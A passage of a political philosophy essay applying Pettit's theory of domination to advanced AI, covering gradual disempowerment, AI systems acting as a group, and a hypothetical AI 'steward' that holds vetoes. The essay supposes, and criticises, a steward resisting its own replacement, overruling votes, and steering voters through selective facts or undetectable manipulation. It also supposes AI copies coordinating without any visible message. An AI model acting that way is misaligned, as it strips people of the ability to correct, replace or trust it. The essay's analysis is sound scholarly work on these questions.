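Pettit can accommodate agenda control, which he already counts as a way of removing an option, and deliberate manipulation. He has much more trouble with the last two dimensions when nobody intends the effect. Allen's main example is the subordination of women, which she thinks can persist through markets, stereotypes and habits even where no individual man has a master's power over a woman.

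She draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who gave the example of Sandy, a single mother whose landlord sells her building to a developer. Sandy cannot find a flat she can afford near her job and faces homelessness, even though the landlord, the letting agents and her employer have all behaved acceptably. Young called this structural injustice. Unlike the harm done by a flood, Sandy's situation results from a housing market that people made and could change.

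Pettit can agree that Sandy has suffered an injustice without agreeing that anyone dominates her. Someone who complains of domination is asking another agent to give up a power, and a housing market cannot do that. If every pattern that limits people's choices counted as domination, the word would no longer identify what is wrong with having a master. But if we look only for masters, we may overlook the people with the most to complain about. The German philosopher Rainer Forst offers a middle position. As Buckinx and colleagues report, he thinks people are dominated when they live under an order that nobody can properly justify to them, and also when they have no institution in which to demand a justification. Sandy's problem fits this description because there is no office where she could ask for a justification of how the housing market affects her.

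### Many AI systems and no steward

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI systems take over this work, institutions have less reason to treat people well. These losses of control also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits to shape the law, and governments that get their revenue from those companies have less reason to listen to voters.

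Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares this prospect to the situation of oil-rich countries. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its people's work and taxes, and many such governments give their people little say. Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they predate it. But Norway still needed its people for nearly everything except producing oil revenue, and AI could remove that need too.

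A country might reach this position by sensible steps. Suppose its finance ministry lets an AI system forecast revenue, then draft the budget, then negotiate with its lenders' AI systems. Each step saves money and gives better results. After twenty years, no official can check the budget unaided, and the country would pay more for its loans if it went back to human drafting. Parliament can still vote to go back, just as either country in the tax example can vote for a rate of 30 per cent.

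This could happen even if every AI system faithfully served the people who used it and they asked it to protect their influence, because the competition would remain. In the tax example, advisers loyal to countries A and B would each recommend that their own country cut its rate. Good advisers might help the two governments negotiate a common rate where agreements are easy to make and enforce, but elsewhere better advice may only speed up the competition.

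Pettit's theory can explain much of what would be wrong with such a world, because it would still contain many agents. A company that could switch off a ministry's AI system at will, and knew it, would have power over that government. The state would also be an agent, and if officials could ignore voters without consequences, the government would subject its own citizens to public domination. On this view, the masters would be human, and the AI systems would only have removed what used to keep them in check.

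The AI systems, acting as a group, might also dominate people. Pettit distinguishes two sorts of group that can do this. A plan-making group, such as a local council, works out what to do as new situations arise. A plan-taking group, such as a team of lifeguards, has a ready response for each of a limited number of situations, like a swimmer getting cramp or being carried out to sea. The lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Members of both sorts of group know that they share a goal and expect one another to play their parts.

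Suppose every bank in a country uses an AI system to screen customers for fraud, and a woman whom one bank rejects can expect the others to reject her too. If the systems are carrying out a common plan, and each relies on the others to do so, they form a plan-taking group that can shut her out of ordinary economic life. If each system instead arrived at the same rule separately and takes no account of the others, then on Pettit's view no group dominates her, although she still cannot open an account anywhere. The critics are right that her situation is equally bad in both cases. But in the first case a group could let her in, while in the second she would have to persuade each bank separately or get the law changed.

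The distinction between the two cases may also be less sharp for AI systems than for people. In Pettit's café, hostile customers do not dominate a newcomer as a group until they know they would back one another up. People usually have to talk or watch one another to find this out. Copies of a single AI model might not need to, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Copies working in a thousand different ministries could then become a group agent, in effect a steward, without any meeting or message for people to notice.

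Lovett and the philosopher Christian List would judge the banks differently because, as Blunt reports, they hold that power is arbitrary only if impartial rules do not constrain it from outside. If a regulator made every bank's system apply one published rule to everybody, nobody would, on their view, have arbitrary power over the rejected customer. Republicans who require popular control would still ask who could change the rule. That is the better question for a world run by AI, since software can apply a rule with perfect consistency after the people living under it have lost any means of changing it.

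In the remaining case, no agent has gained any power. States and companies compete, every AI system does its own job, and presidents and chief executives are as unable to change course as anyone else. Pettit would have to say that nobody is dominated, though people might be in serious trouble. Laborde could call this systemic domination, and Allen would add that people who had grown up with AI advisers might no longer want to decide things for themselves.

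A more precise word for the loss is disenfranchisement, which Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines as the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It goes further than the loss of democracy, because even a dictator's whims are a form of human influence. Bales distinguishes it from two other ways AI could disempower people: domination, which is illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation, which is the loss of their power to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships. People in the leaderless world could be disenfranchised even if nobody dominated them, so Pettit can recognise that they have lost something important without giving up his view that only agents dominate.

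Bales mentions a form of disempowerment in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape, but his paper is about AI systems that actively seize power. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The gradual route could happen without any one system becoming that powerful, if people kept handing over decisions and found that they would lose too much by taking them back. This is easier to imagine, but it also leaves many years in which people could notice and respond.

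### When one system has the final say

The dispute about structures matters much less once there is a steward, because a steward is plainly an agent. Sorting the two worlds by the three kinds of disempowerment shows where they differ:

| Loss | Many AI systems, no steward | Limited steward |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | By states, companies or groups of AI systems, where they have unchecked power | By the steward, if unused power counts |
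| Incapacitation | Possible, if people lose their incomes or basic services | None, since private life is secure |
| Disenfranchisement | Possibly on every public matter | On the five reserved matters |

Judged by this table alone, the steward may be the better prospect. It leaves most public business to people and could free them from some of the competition that traps them. For example, governments might all prefer to ban a dangerous technology, but each might be afraid to stop first. A steward that enforced the ban would spare them the race, and the money they saved would increase their positive sovereignty, in Ronzoni's sense, over schools and hospitals. People could also petition the steward and ask for its reasons, which they cannot do with a market.

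What people would give up to a steward depends on whether its power is systemic or agent-relative, in Laborde's terms. If its power were systemic, it would depend on human officials and soldiers who carried out its decisions because the law told them to. They could stop, as people stopped returning runaway slaves. If its power were agent-relative, and it could enforce its decisions alone, repealing the law that set it up would no more stop it than a law would stop a gunman. A steward might begin with systemic power and acquire agent-relative power as people gave it more machines to run.

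The two worlds also differ in what people could do if they all agreed. In the tax example, the two governments are stuck only until they sign an enforceable treaty, and then nobody can stop them. The steward could block a plan for settling space even if every government and every voter on earth agreed to it.

A world that relied on many AI systems could come close to this. If the systems ran the power grids and the food supply, switching them off might lead to famine, so people could not withdraw even if they all agreed to. But they could make withdrawal less harmful over twenty or thirty years by training engineers and maintaining older equipment, and no one would have the authority to forbid this work. A global steward would have that authority, because its powers include deciding whether it is replaced.

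## Whose will an AI steward would carry out

Republicans would compare rule by a steward with rule by a foreign power, but human beings would have built the steward, so it is not obvious that it would be foreign to them. A foreign ruler usually has its own population, territory and interests, and it answers to somebody other than the people it rules. A comparison with British rule in India shows how an AI steward would differ:

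| | Britain in India | An AI steward |
|---|---|---|
| Population of its own | The British at home | None |
| Territory of its own | The British Isles | None, though its computers stand on some country's land |
| Interests of its own | Trade, revenue and soldiers | Its goals, and staying in place to pursue them |
| Whom it answers to | Parliament and voters in Britain | Whoever can direct it, or nobody |

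A steward with no home population would have no people of its own to enrich at its subjects' expense, which counts in its favour. In the late nineteenth century the Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji complained that Britain was draining India's wealth, partly by spending Indian taxes on salaries and pensions that ended up in Britain. But India's rulers also answered to British voters, and Naoroji made use of this. In 1892 he won a London seat in the House of Commons and put India's case to the parliament that governed it. If a steward answered to nobody, its subjects would have no voters or parliament to persuade.

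For Pettit, a local despot can dominate people as much as a colonial governor can, so an AI steward could dominate humanity even though human beings built it. Citizens raise and pay for their country's army, but a general who uses it to seize power is still their master. Whether the steward dominates people depends more on whose will it carries out, and whether the people subject to it control that will, than on who built it.

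### Whether an AI can be a master

Some republicans would deny that an AI system has a will. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated systems are not agents and have no intentions, so they cannot dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. This is convincing for one of their examples, a camera that tickets drivers who run red lights, because drivers have no need to win the camera's favor. But their argument concerns systems that apply rules without discretion, and the steward has to weigh considerations to decide questions that no rule answers, such as whether people should settle Mars.

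Leading developers also want their systems to use judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes changes made in October 2026 to the company's public account of how its models should behave. It says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. An AI system built this way would be much more like an official using discretion than a traffic camera applying a fixed rule.

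Under Pettit's test for agency, an agent pursues its purposes fairly reliably and, in doing so, relies on fairly reliable judgments about its circumstances. The test concerns what a system does, not what it is made of or whether it feels anything. States and companies pass, although few people think they have feelings. A steward would also pass if it aimed at peace, worked out that a certain arms build-up would lead to war, and stopped the build-up.

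Whether an AI steward is conscious may matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it, but it seems irrelevant to whether they are in its power. If the steward pursues aims, anticipates resistance and can overcome it, people have the same reason to ask its permission either way. A critic could reply that states, unlike AI systems, are made up of conscious people who supply the intentions and the knowledge, and that perhaps a state dominates people only because its officials do. But on that view, whether a steward dominates people would depend on whether it is conscious, which they may have no way to discover.

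Dominators must also know about their power, like the hostile customers in Pettit's café. A natural test for an AI is whether it takes its power into account when planning. A steward that considers using its veto and decides against it knows that it has one. A train-scheduling program might be able to cut off a rebellious city, but if it has no representation of cities or rebellions, it does not know that it could.

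Pettit also distinguishes mute agents from "conversable" ones. Simple robots and animals are mute, so others have to infer their goals from their behaviour. People, churches, companies and states are conversable. They state their attitudes, make promises, invite others to rely on them, and accept complaints and penalties if they break their word. The steward can talk, since it answers petitions. Like an absolute monarch, it might make sincere promises and sometimes keep them, but nobody could penalise it for breaking them. If it promised to permit a line of research and then forbade it, people could only complain.

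Pettit's definition of domination requires only that the dominator be an agent, so even a mute robot that knew it could lock a town's gates might dominate the town's residents. People who can talk to their master are in a better position because they can argue with it, but it still has power over them.

Suppose, though, that Sparks and Jayaram are right and the steward has no will. They describe automated systems as tools that can serve public purposes, but such tools can serve private purposes just as well. People would then need to know who was using the steward. One way to find out whose will it carries out is to ask whose change of mind would change its decisions.

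### The steward's own will

If the steward's decisions would change only when it changed its own mind, it carries out its own will, even if its makers gave it all its aims. Parents and teachers give children many of their aims, and a prince who learned his values from a kind tutor still rules by his own will once he is king, because the tutor can no longer redirect him.

Sparrow fears this steward, and its subjects' complaint is against the steward alone. Its interests can conflict with theirs even if it is neither greedy nor cruel. Almost any aim, including a kind one, is easier to pursue in office than out of it, so a steward that cares about peace has a reason to stay in power. When people ask it to step down, it is deciding a matter in which it has a stake. This conflict would remain even if the steward had no people, territory or treasury to look after.

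### Whoever directs it

If a company's board or a government's ministers could change the steward's decisions, some people would dominate the rest through it. Sparks and Jayaram accept that this can happen. They imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Citizens have no say in who runs the bank, customers cannot contest the algorithm's decisions, and it uses factors that not everyone could accept, so it carries out the bankers' will. The same algorithm might reduce domination if the public's representatives had introduced it, people could appeal its decisions, and it used only factors that everyone could accept.

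Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that technology companies already have this kind of power. Their social media algorithms can influence people's opinions and elections by choosing what they see, and those people have hardly any way to hold the companies to account. National governments may also be unable to do so, because the companies work across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond. One of Hamilton's examples is a man shopping for an engagement ring who browses privately so that advertisements do not reveal his plans. He is adjusting his behaviour to a power he cannot check, although much less is at stake than when an AI steward can veto peace treaties.

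AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these suggest who would direct a steward built on the same principles. In the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples are little help in hard cases because several considerations all support the same answer. He otherwise found the document much like its predecessor.

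Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires models to accept being shut down. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety. Anthropic bases this on its legal responsibility for the model, not on any claim to be wiser than other people. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

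All three companies are writing about assistants, not rulers, and a republican should find much of this reassuring in an assistant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. A model that did pursue it that way might become a steward without anyone having decided to create one. But a steward that answered to its developer would be alarming. If it had the final say over war and peace, everyone else would answer to the developer on those matters too, and "human control" would mean control by a few humans. Kolodny, who holds that only natural persons can be anyone's superiors, would then have as much reason to object as Pettit.

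A company's formal control of the steward might not last, either. In the seventh and eighth centuries, the Frankish kings kept their throne while officials called mayors of the palace came to run the kingdom. In 751 one mayor, Pippin, took the crown as well. A board that approved whatever its steward advised because no member could follow the reasoning would be in a similar position to the last of those kings. Its members could in principle overrule the steward, but they would have no views of their own about what to do instead.

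### The generation that built it

A steward might instead carry out instructions that its designers had made impossible to change. Even if the whole world had agreed on them in a referendum, so that no company or country was in charge, everyone born later would live under terms that other people had chosen.

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had a right to bind later ones. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used mortality tables to calculate that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. Madison replied that later generations also inherit improvements, which they can fairly help to pay for, and that people who leave a law in place tacitly accept it. His second point holds only if people can repeal the law, which they could not do under an unchangeable steward.

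In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives a reason to worry about what such instructions would contain. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Some would be horrified that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. If they had built a steward and given it their morality, it might still be enforcing that morality now. Yudkowsky expects that something about even a good distant future would horrify people today. He therefore opposes giving an AI a fixed list of moral principles, and remarks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

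It is less clear that the designers, once dead, would dominate later generations. The dead cannot decide anything, so they have no power to interfere. A written constitution needs living judges and officials to apply it, and they can reinterpret it or, as a last resort, ignore it. A steward that enforced its own instructions, however, would not need such people. But no instructions could foresee every case, so the steward would have to decide how its designers' words applied to technologies they had never imagined. If nobody could correct its interpretation, the living would be subject to the steward's will. There would be no agent in charge only if the instructions left nothing to interpret, and even then people would have lost control.

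### What humanity would want

A defender of the steward could say that it should carry out humanity's own will. Yudkowsky's essay contains the best-known proposal for how an AI might do this. He begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

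Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone at once. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where these improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky describes three things that could make the result less trustworthy:

- *Spread*: the AI cannot predict what someone would want.
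- *Muddle*: their wishes contradict one another.
- *Distance*: the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. It would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. By the end of the essay, Yudkowsky saw these weightings as guesses about how a good world might run, not as necessary to the initial design. That design was only supposed to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be a legislature or no AI at all. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

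Yudkowsky shares many of the republicans' worries. He says the programmers have no right to a larger say than anyone else, and he wants to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He thinks one advantage of his proposal is that people would never hand their future over to "an external god".

Acting on what people would want is different from being under their control. Suppose a husband always orders for his wife in restaurants and picks what she would have chosen after studying the menu. He is doing her a favour if the waiter will also take an order from her. But if the waiter listens only to him, she gets the same food but depends on him to keep guessing well and to keep caring what she wants.

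An example with invented numbers makes the same point about the steward. Suppose humanity votes on 100 questions, and in 90 of them the vote matches its extrapolated volition. A steward that always follows the extrapolated volition will give people what they voted for 90 times. To measure their control, however, we have to keep everything else the same, including what they would want on reflection, and change only the vote:

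control by voters = P(X if they vote for X) − P(X if they vote for Y).

If extrapolated volition favours X, the steward chooses X whatever people actually decide, so the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. If it favours Y, the difference is 0 − 0 = 0. People therefore have no control, even though they get their way nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky would give actual decisions some weight, so the difference could be above zero in his version. But he thinks the extrapolation may override a decision that would predictably horrify people's future selves.

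Yudkowsky is stricter about human helpers. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks another person should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to run one another's lives. He does not think the same rule suits an AI with enormous power. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would be little better than a bullet. This is a good reason not to build an AI that grants every wish, but a weaker reason to let an AI overrule a considered vote by billions of people who have heard its warning, since refusing to help someone is different from stopping them.

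Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not explain itself, because people should develop their own philosophies and might stop if they could look up the conclusions they were going to reach. The concern is reasonable, but without an explanation people could not tell whether the steward had extrapolated their will correctly, made a mistake, or stopped extrapolating and started pursuing its own goals.

The proposal includes some safeguards. Before the AI starts, the programmers may switch it off, and they might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. They may not steer the AI, because that would be taking over the world. But these safeguards give a veto to only a handful of people, and only beforehand. Yudkowsky also admits that four-fifths of humanity might turn out to want to disenfranchise the rest, and he would not rule this out in advance. That minority would have no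 more control over humanity's extrapolated will than over a despot's.

The strongest republican point in the proposal's favour is that Yudkowsky expects direct voting to replace it once people are wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Colonial powers made similar promises. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations placed several territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations" until they could stand alone, and those nations had a large say in when that would be. Yudkowsky's AI is assumed to be a more honest judge of readiness, but people who thought they were ready could not make it hand over to direct voting.

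The founding generation might also never give up control. The AI would begin with the wishes of people alive when it started. Yudkowsky guesses that they might impose a permanent bill of rights on every later system, even if humanity changed its mind. Later generations would then be living under a prediction of what people long dead would have wished.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit sorts defences of state power by whether they appeal to its benefits, the merits of those who hold it, or its relation to the will of the people under it. He prefers the third kind, but argues that only their actual control of that power prevents domination. An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated volition might do very well on benefits and merit. It would also respect people's will in a way, but they could not force it to.

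### Control with permission

Pettit thinks that interference does not dominate people if they have permitted it and can stop it. His example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks. He tells his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs to be let go. When he does beg, they tie him tighter. They are interfering with him severely, but on his orders.

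The comparison with Ulysses only partly supports the steward. A defender might say that humanity could bind itself as he did, for instance by asking an AI to stop it from building a dangerous weapon in a moment of panic. Ulysses cannot withdraw his permission while the Sirens are singing, but once the ship has passed the island, the sailors untie him and he is their captain again. Because the steward has power over its own replacement, people could not be sure of ever being released, since they would need the steward's agreement.

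It also matters that Ulysses actually gave the order. Suppose the sailors had tied him up without asking, because they had concluded that a wiser Ulysses would have wanted it. They might have saved his life, and he might have thanked them, but he would have learned that they could tie him up whenever they judged it best. People under an AI that acts on their extrapolated volition are in the same position. If humanity had asked for the steward, for a limited time and with a way to end the arrangement, the steward would be much more like a crew following orders.

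### A steward that wins every argument

The other kind of control that Pettit accepts is giving people reasons they are free to reject. Suppose the steward gives up its vetoes. People decide the five matters by vote, and the steward only tells them what it thinks and why, but it is very persuasive. Without its advice, they would choose a moratorium on settling Mars with probability 0.6. If the steward argues for the moratorium, the probability rises to 0.98, and if it argues against, it falls to 0.03.

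The repaired measure of control compares what happens when a steward has different preferences. This adviser scores 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. The steward that could overrule votes and succeeded seven times in eight scored 0.875, so by this measure the adviser has more control over humanity.

Pettit would say that the success rate is irrelevant, because people can ignore the advice without suffering for it. He is right that a high success rate does not amount to domination. A patient who follows her doctor's advice for thirty years is not in the doctor's power if she could have refused it each time. But it matters why the advice succeeds. A mathematician can convince nearly everyone who follows her proof, but only if the theorem is true. The steward could have won the vote on Mars for either side, so the result depended much more on which side it took than on the merits of settling Mars.

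The steward might be able to steer voters by manipulating them, which Pettit counts as interference. The harder case is a steward that never lies or plays on anyone's fears. There are good reasons both for settling Mars soon and for waiting, and the steward can choose which facts to tell each voter and in what order. Voters then reason sensibly from what they have heard and are free to vote the other way. Whether this is domination seems to depend on what else they can find out. If rival advisers bring up whatever the steward leaves out, the steward is only a very good advocate. If nobody else understands the subject well enough to do that, the steward's choice of what to mention can mislead voters as much as lying would.

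A steward that always described both sides fairly could still dominate people. If it could manipulate them without their noticing, it would have unchecked power to misrepresent their options, and they could no more enforce its honesty than its other kindnesses. So even if the steward gave up all five vetoes, it could still dominate people who had no way to tell when it was deceiving them.

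## What self-determination would require under a steward

Someone who spends too much on weekend trips abroad might give her passport to a friend and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. If she begs for it on a Friday night and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms. Pettit uses this example, which resembles the story of Ulysses and his sailors, to ask how citizens could have the same kind of control over a state that taxes and coerces them.

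Citizens' position differs from hers in three ways. They are born under a state, whereas she set up the arrangement herself. The state rules millions of people, none of whom can fairly expect to set its terms alone, while her friend has power only over her. And citizens disagree about the terms, while she knows which ones she wants. Pettit thinks that being born under a state gives people no grounds for complaint, because the system of states is a legacy of history that no agent imposed. A steward, however, would exist because particular people decided to build it, and it would stay in office because they, or it, kept it there. Humanity would therefore need control over whether to have a steward at all, as well as over what the steward decides.

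### Three conditions for control

Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) argues that a state can coerce people without dominating them if they have the right kind of control over it. This control must be:

1. *Equally shared.* All citizens have the same opportunity to influence the government, and their influence pushes it in a direction that each of them can accept.
2. *Independent of the ruler's willingness.* People would keep their control even if the ruler no longer wanted them to have it.
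3. *Effective.* The ruler has so little discretion that people who lose have no reason to blame its will.

Control is more than influence. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, repeats Pettit's example of someone waving his arms in the middle of a junction. He influences the traffic by causing chaos, but a police officer waving her arms there controls it, because her signals give it a direction.

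One case can show what each condition requires. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Suppose that heritable edits like these have become much safer, and that voters in every region elect a world assembly of 600 members. After years of debate, the assembly votes 360 to 240 to let parents make heritable changes that prevent disease. Human biology is one of the steward's reserved matters, and the steward refuses because it thinks nobody can yet foresee the effects over ten generations. It is sincere and may well be right.

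Equality is the easiest condition to meet. Everyone's petition counts the same, and since nobody has any control over the steward, nobody has more than anyone else.

The assembly's control also depends on the steward's willingness, and would have even if the steward had agreed. In 1766 the British Parliament gave way to American protests and repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on printed paper, but it also passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the colonies. Pettit points out that this claim particularly enraged the colonists, although they had just got the repeal they asked for.

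The assembly's control is also not effective. Even if the steward has accepted 95 of the assembly's last 100 bills on human biology, the assembly has no way to put the other five into effect.

Defenders of the steward might again say that its good will is never going to change. Pettit answers that even virtuous rulers can become corrupt or give in to temptation, and he calls the idea of incorruptible rulers fantastical.

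It may be less fantastical for an AI. But Pettit has another argument, about a robot with no will of its own, designed to do whatever citizens wish. He doubts that it could keep up with changes in technology and in what people take their interests to be. Even if it could, people would need some way to decide whether to keep it, or later generations would be subject to the will of those who installed it. Genetics makes this a practical worry, because ideas about what counts as a disease change. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A kind steward might also revise its list of diseases, but people who disagreed with the list could not change it themselves.

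### Neither unanimity nor majority rule

The assembly's own vote also needs defending, since 240 members opposed it. Requiring everyone to agree would protect them, but it would also give every member the steward's veto, so one member could keep the ban on heritable changes in place against the wishes of the other 599. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any member of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament could use such a veto to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers bribed members to do this, which helped keep the country weak until they divided it up among themselves.

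Bare majority rule fails when the same people always lose. Pettit calls them a "sticky minority", according to IEET, a technology think tank. Unionists won every election to Northern Ireland's parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972. Catholics, about a third of the population, could vote but had almost no prospect of governing. If the 240 members who opposed genetic changes represented religious communities that lost every vote on human biology, those communities would live under the majority's will much as everyone lives under the steward's will.

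Pettit proposes instead that government should act on standards that everyone joins in imposing. Families with inherited diseases, disability groups and churches will disagree about the bill. But to persuade one another, they have to give reasons that the others recognise as relevant, such as safety, fairness and the interests of children. Over time, this rules out proposals that nobody could defend in these terms, such as compulsory editing or selling licences to the highest bidder. The standards also become more exact, as when Americans came to reject the idea that separate schools for black and white children could be equal. A majority vote can then decide among the remaining proposals, if people can defend the use of a vote in the same terms.

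Ingham objects that this gives people less than Pettit promises. A policy can meet every standard that everyone shares and still be unacceptable to everyone, because each person rejects it on grounds that some others don't accept. Ingham's example concerns economic justice, but the same thing could happen with the genome. Suppose there are three options: a complete ban, repairs of serious diseases only, and any change parents want. There are two camps:

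- Camp A holds that changes must be safe and must not give anyone an advantage over others. It regards all three options as safe, but the standard about advantage rules out free choice for parents.
- Camp B accepts both standards and also believes that nobody should edit embryos at all.

The shared standards allow a ban or repairs. A ruler that likes free choice best and a ban least will choose repairs, which Camp B opposes. Suppose Camp B then gives up its objection to editing and its standard about advantage, and decides that doctors should repair serious diseases and do nothing else. It now wants what the ruler chose. But safety is the only standard the camps still share, so the ruler can switch to free choice, which both camps reject. Ingham proves that, in his model of Pettit's theory, perverse results like this are always possible unless a single citizen's standards determine policy.

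Pettit could reply that both camps still reject free choice, and that their agreement should bind the ruler whatever their reasons. That would solve the problem in this example, but people would need a way, such as a vote, to act together on a conclusion they reach for different reasons. A steward that respected every shared standard but ignored votes would keep all the discretion that the standards left open.

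Pettit says that even a ruling committee that always respected the shared standards would dominate people if nothing forced it to respect them. To force a government to do so, he wants people to have three kinds of control over it. Disciplinary control limits what officials can do, through the rule of law, entrenched rights and the separation of powers. Contestatory control lets people challenge decisions through the courts, the media and protests. Selectional control lets them choose officials, or at least control how officials get their posts. According to a lecture handout from Colorado State University (2025), the result is a "polycentric" system with many channels of popular influence, in which no single elected body has all the power. So even the world assembly should not have unlimited power.

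On this view, the steward's main fault is that people can neither overturn its decisions nor remove it, not that nobody elected it. Pettit prefers that judges, election officials and statisticians be appointed, because having to please voters could distort their work. An AI system could perhaps hold a similar post, such as one licensing genetic treatments, if it had a clear brief and people could challenge its decisions and dismiss it.

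### Bad luck and plain speaking

Under Pettit's tough-luck test, people who lose must be able to regard the result as bad luck. If the steward had accepted the bill, the 240 members who voted against it, and the people they represent, would have lost. They could regard that as bad luck if they had a fair hearing, the bill respected the shared standards, and the system was as responsive to them as to anyone else.

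When the steward refuses the bill, the losers include a couple who both have sickle-cell disease. Any child they conceive together will inherit it, so they cannot avoid it by choosing among their embryos. They have no reason to suspect the steward of hostility or bias. But they still cannot call the refusal bad luck, because Pettit requires that the system not operate "under the direction of a particular will", and this one operates under the steward's.

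People can reasonably resent a decision even when they don't doubt the decider's good intentions. If a father breaks off his adult daughter's engagement because he can see that the marriage will fail, she may resent it because the decision was hers to make, even if she knows that he loves her and suspects that he is right. The couple could feel the same about the steward. The steward differs from a doctor who refuses to prescribe a dangerous drug, which few patients would resent for long. The doctor follows rules that patients can help to change as citizens, but the steward's subjects have no such power over its rules.

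To pass Pettit's straight-talk test, a people's delegates must be able to speak plainly to other powers without pleading. He allows them to bargain hard. The assembly's delegates can be as blunt as they like with a kind steward, but they cannot bargain unless they have something to withhold. A government can refuse to sign a treaty or open its ports. If the steward can enforce its decisions without human help, the delegates have nothing it needs, and once they fail to persuade it, they can only plead, however dignified they are. A test of tone alone would miss this, because good manners on both sides would be enough to pass it.

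### Three changes to the case

Suppose first that the assembly can override the steward with a two-thirds majority. Britain placed a similar limit on its unelected House of Lords, which could block almost any bill until 1911. Since then, the Lords has only been able to delay most bills, and the elected House of Commons can eventually pass them without its consent.

An ordinary bill needs 301 of the assembly's 600 votes, and an override needs 400, so the steward's opposition raises the requirement by 99 votes. The genome bill, with 360 votes, would still fail. But its supporters could spend the next few years trying to win over another 40 members, and if they succeeded, the steward could not block the bill. Many people might welcome a higher threshold for changes that are difficult to undo.

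This arrangement could meet Pettit's conditions if people also controlled the two-thirds rule. Pettit says people must be able to amend the framework through which they control government, though perhaps only by a large majority in a referendum, so that no group can use an amendment to shut others out. If changing the rule required the steward's consent, people could not reduce the weight of its opposition on their own, which might be 99 votes today.

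Suppose the assembly can override a refusal only with the steward's help. The steward runs the computers that license clinics and check their work, and no clinic can make a heritable change until the steward unlocks the equipment. The assembly wins its 400 votes and orders the steward to unlock it. A well-meaning steward would probably obey, but the assembly's control would again depend on the steward's willingness. The US Supreme Court similarly depended on others to enforce its 1832 ruling that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and in 1838 troops drove the Cherokee from their homes.

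Every government depends on people to enforce its laws. But officials who refuse to apply a law usually risk their jobs, and others can replace them. Pettit gives the example of judges who reluctantly impose a sentence because they feel they have no choice. The assembly can rely on help, but it must not depend on a single helper that it can neither compel nor replace. If human engineers could also unlock the equipment, the assembly would no longer need the steward's cooperation, though it would still find it convenient.

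In the last variation, the assembly never proposes anything it expects the steward to refuse. The genome bill never leaves committee, and the steward accepts every bill it receives. During the Cold War, Finland held free elections, but its politicians and publishers similarly took care not to offend the Soviet Union. In 1961, after Moscow asked for military consultations, the leading challenger to Finland's president withdrew from the race.

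Unlike the Finns, people under a kind steward have no reason to be afraid, but the assembly's members might hold back for two other reasons. They may think the steward is probably right about the risks, in which case it has persuaded them as an adviser might. Or they may still want the bill but see no point in spending three years on something that will fail. They could find out which by holding a secret ballot on whether they would pass the bill if the steward could only give advice. If most said yes, the steward's power would be stopping them, even though it had never refused anything. The members would then fail the straight-talk test in an unusual way, since they would not even ask for what they wanted.

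### When there is only one people

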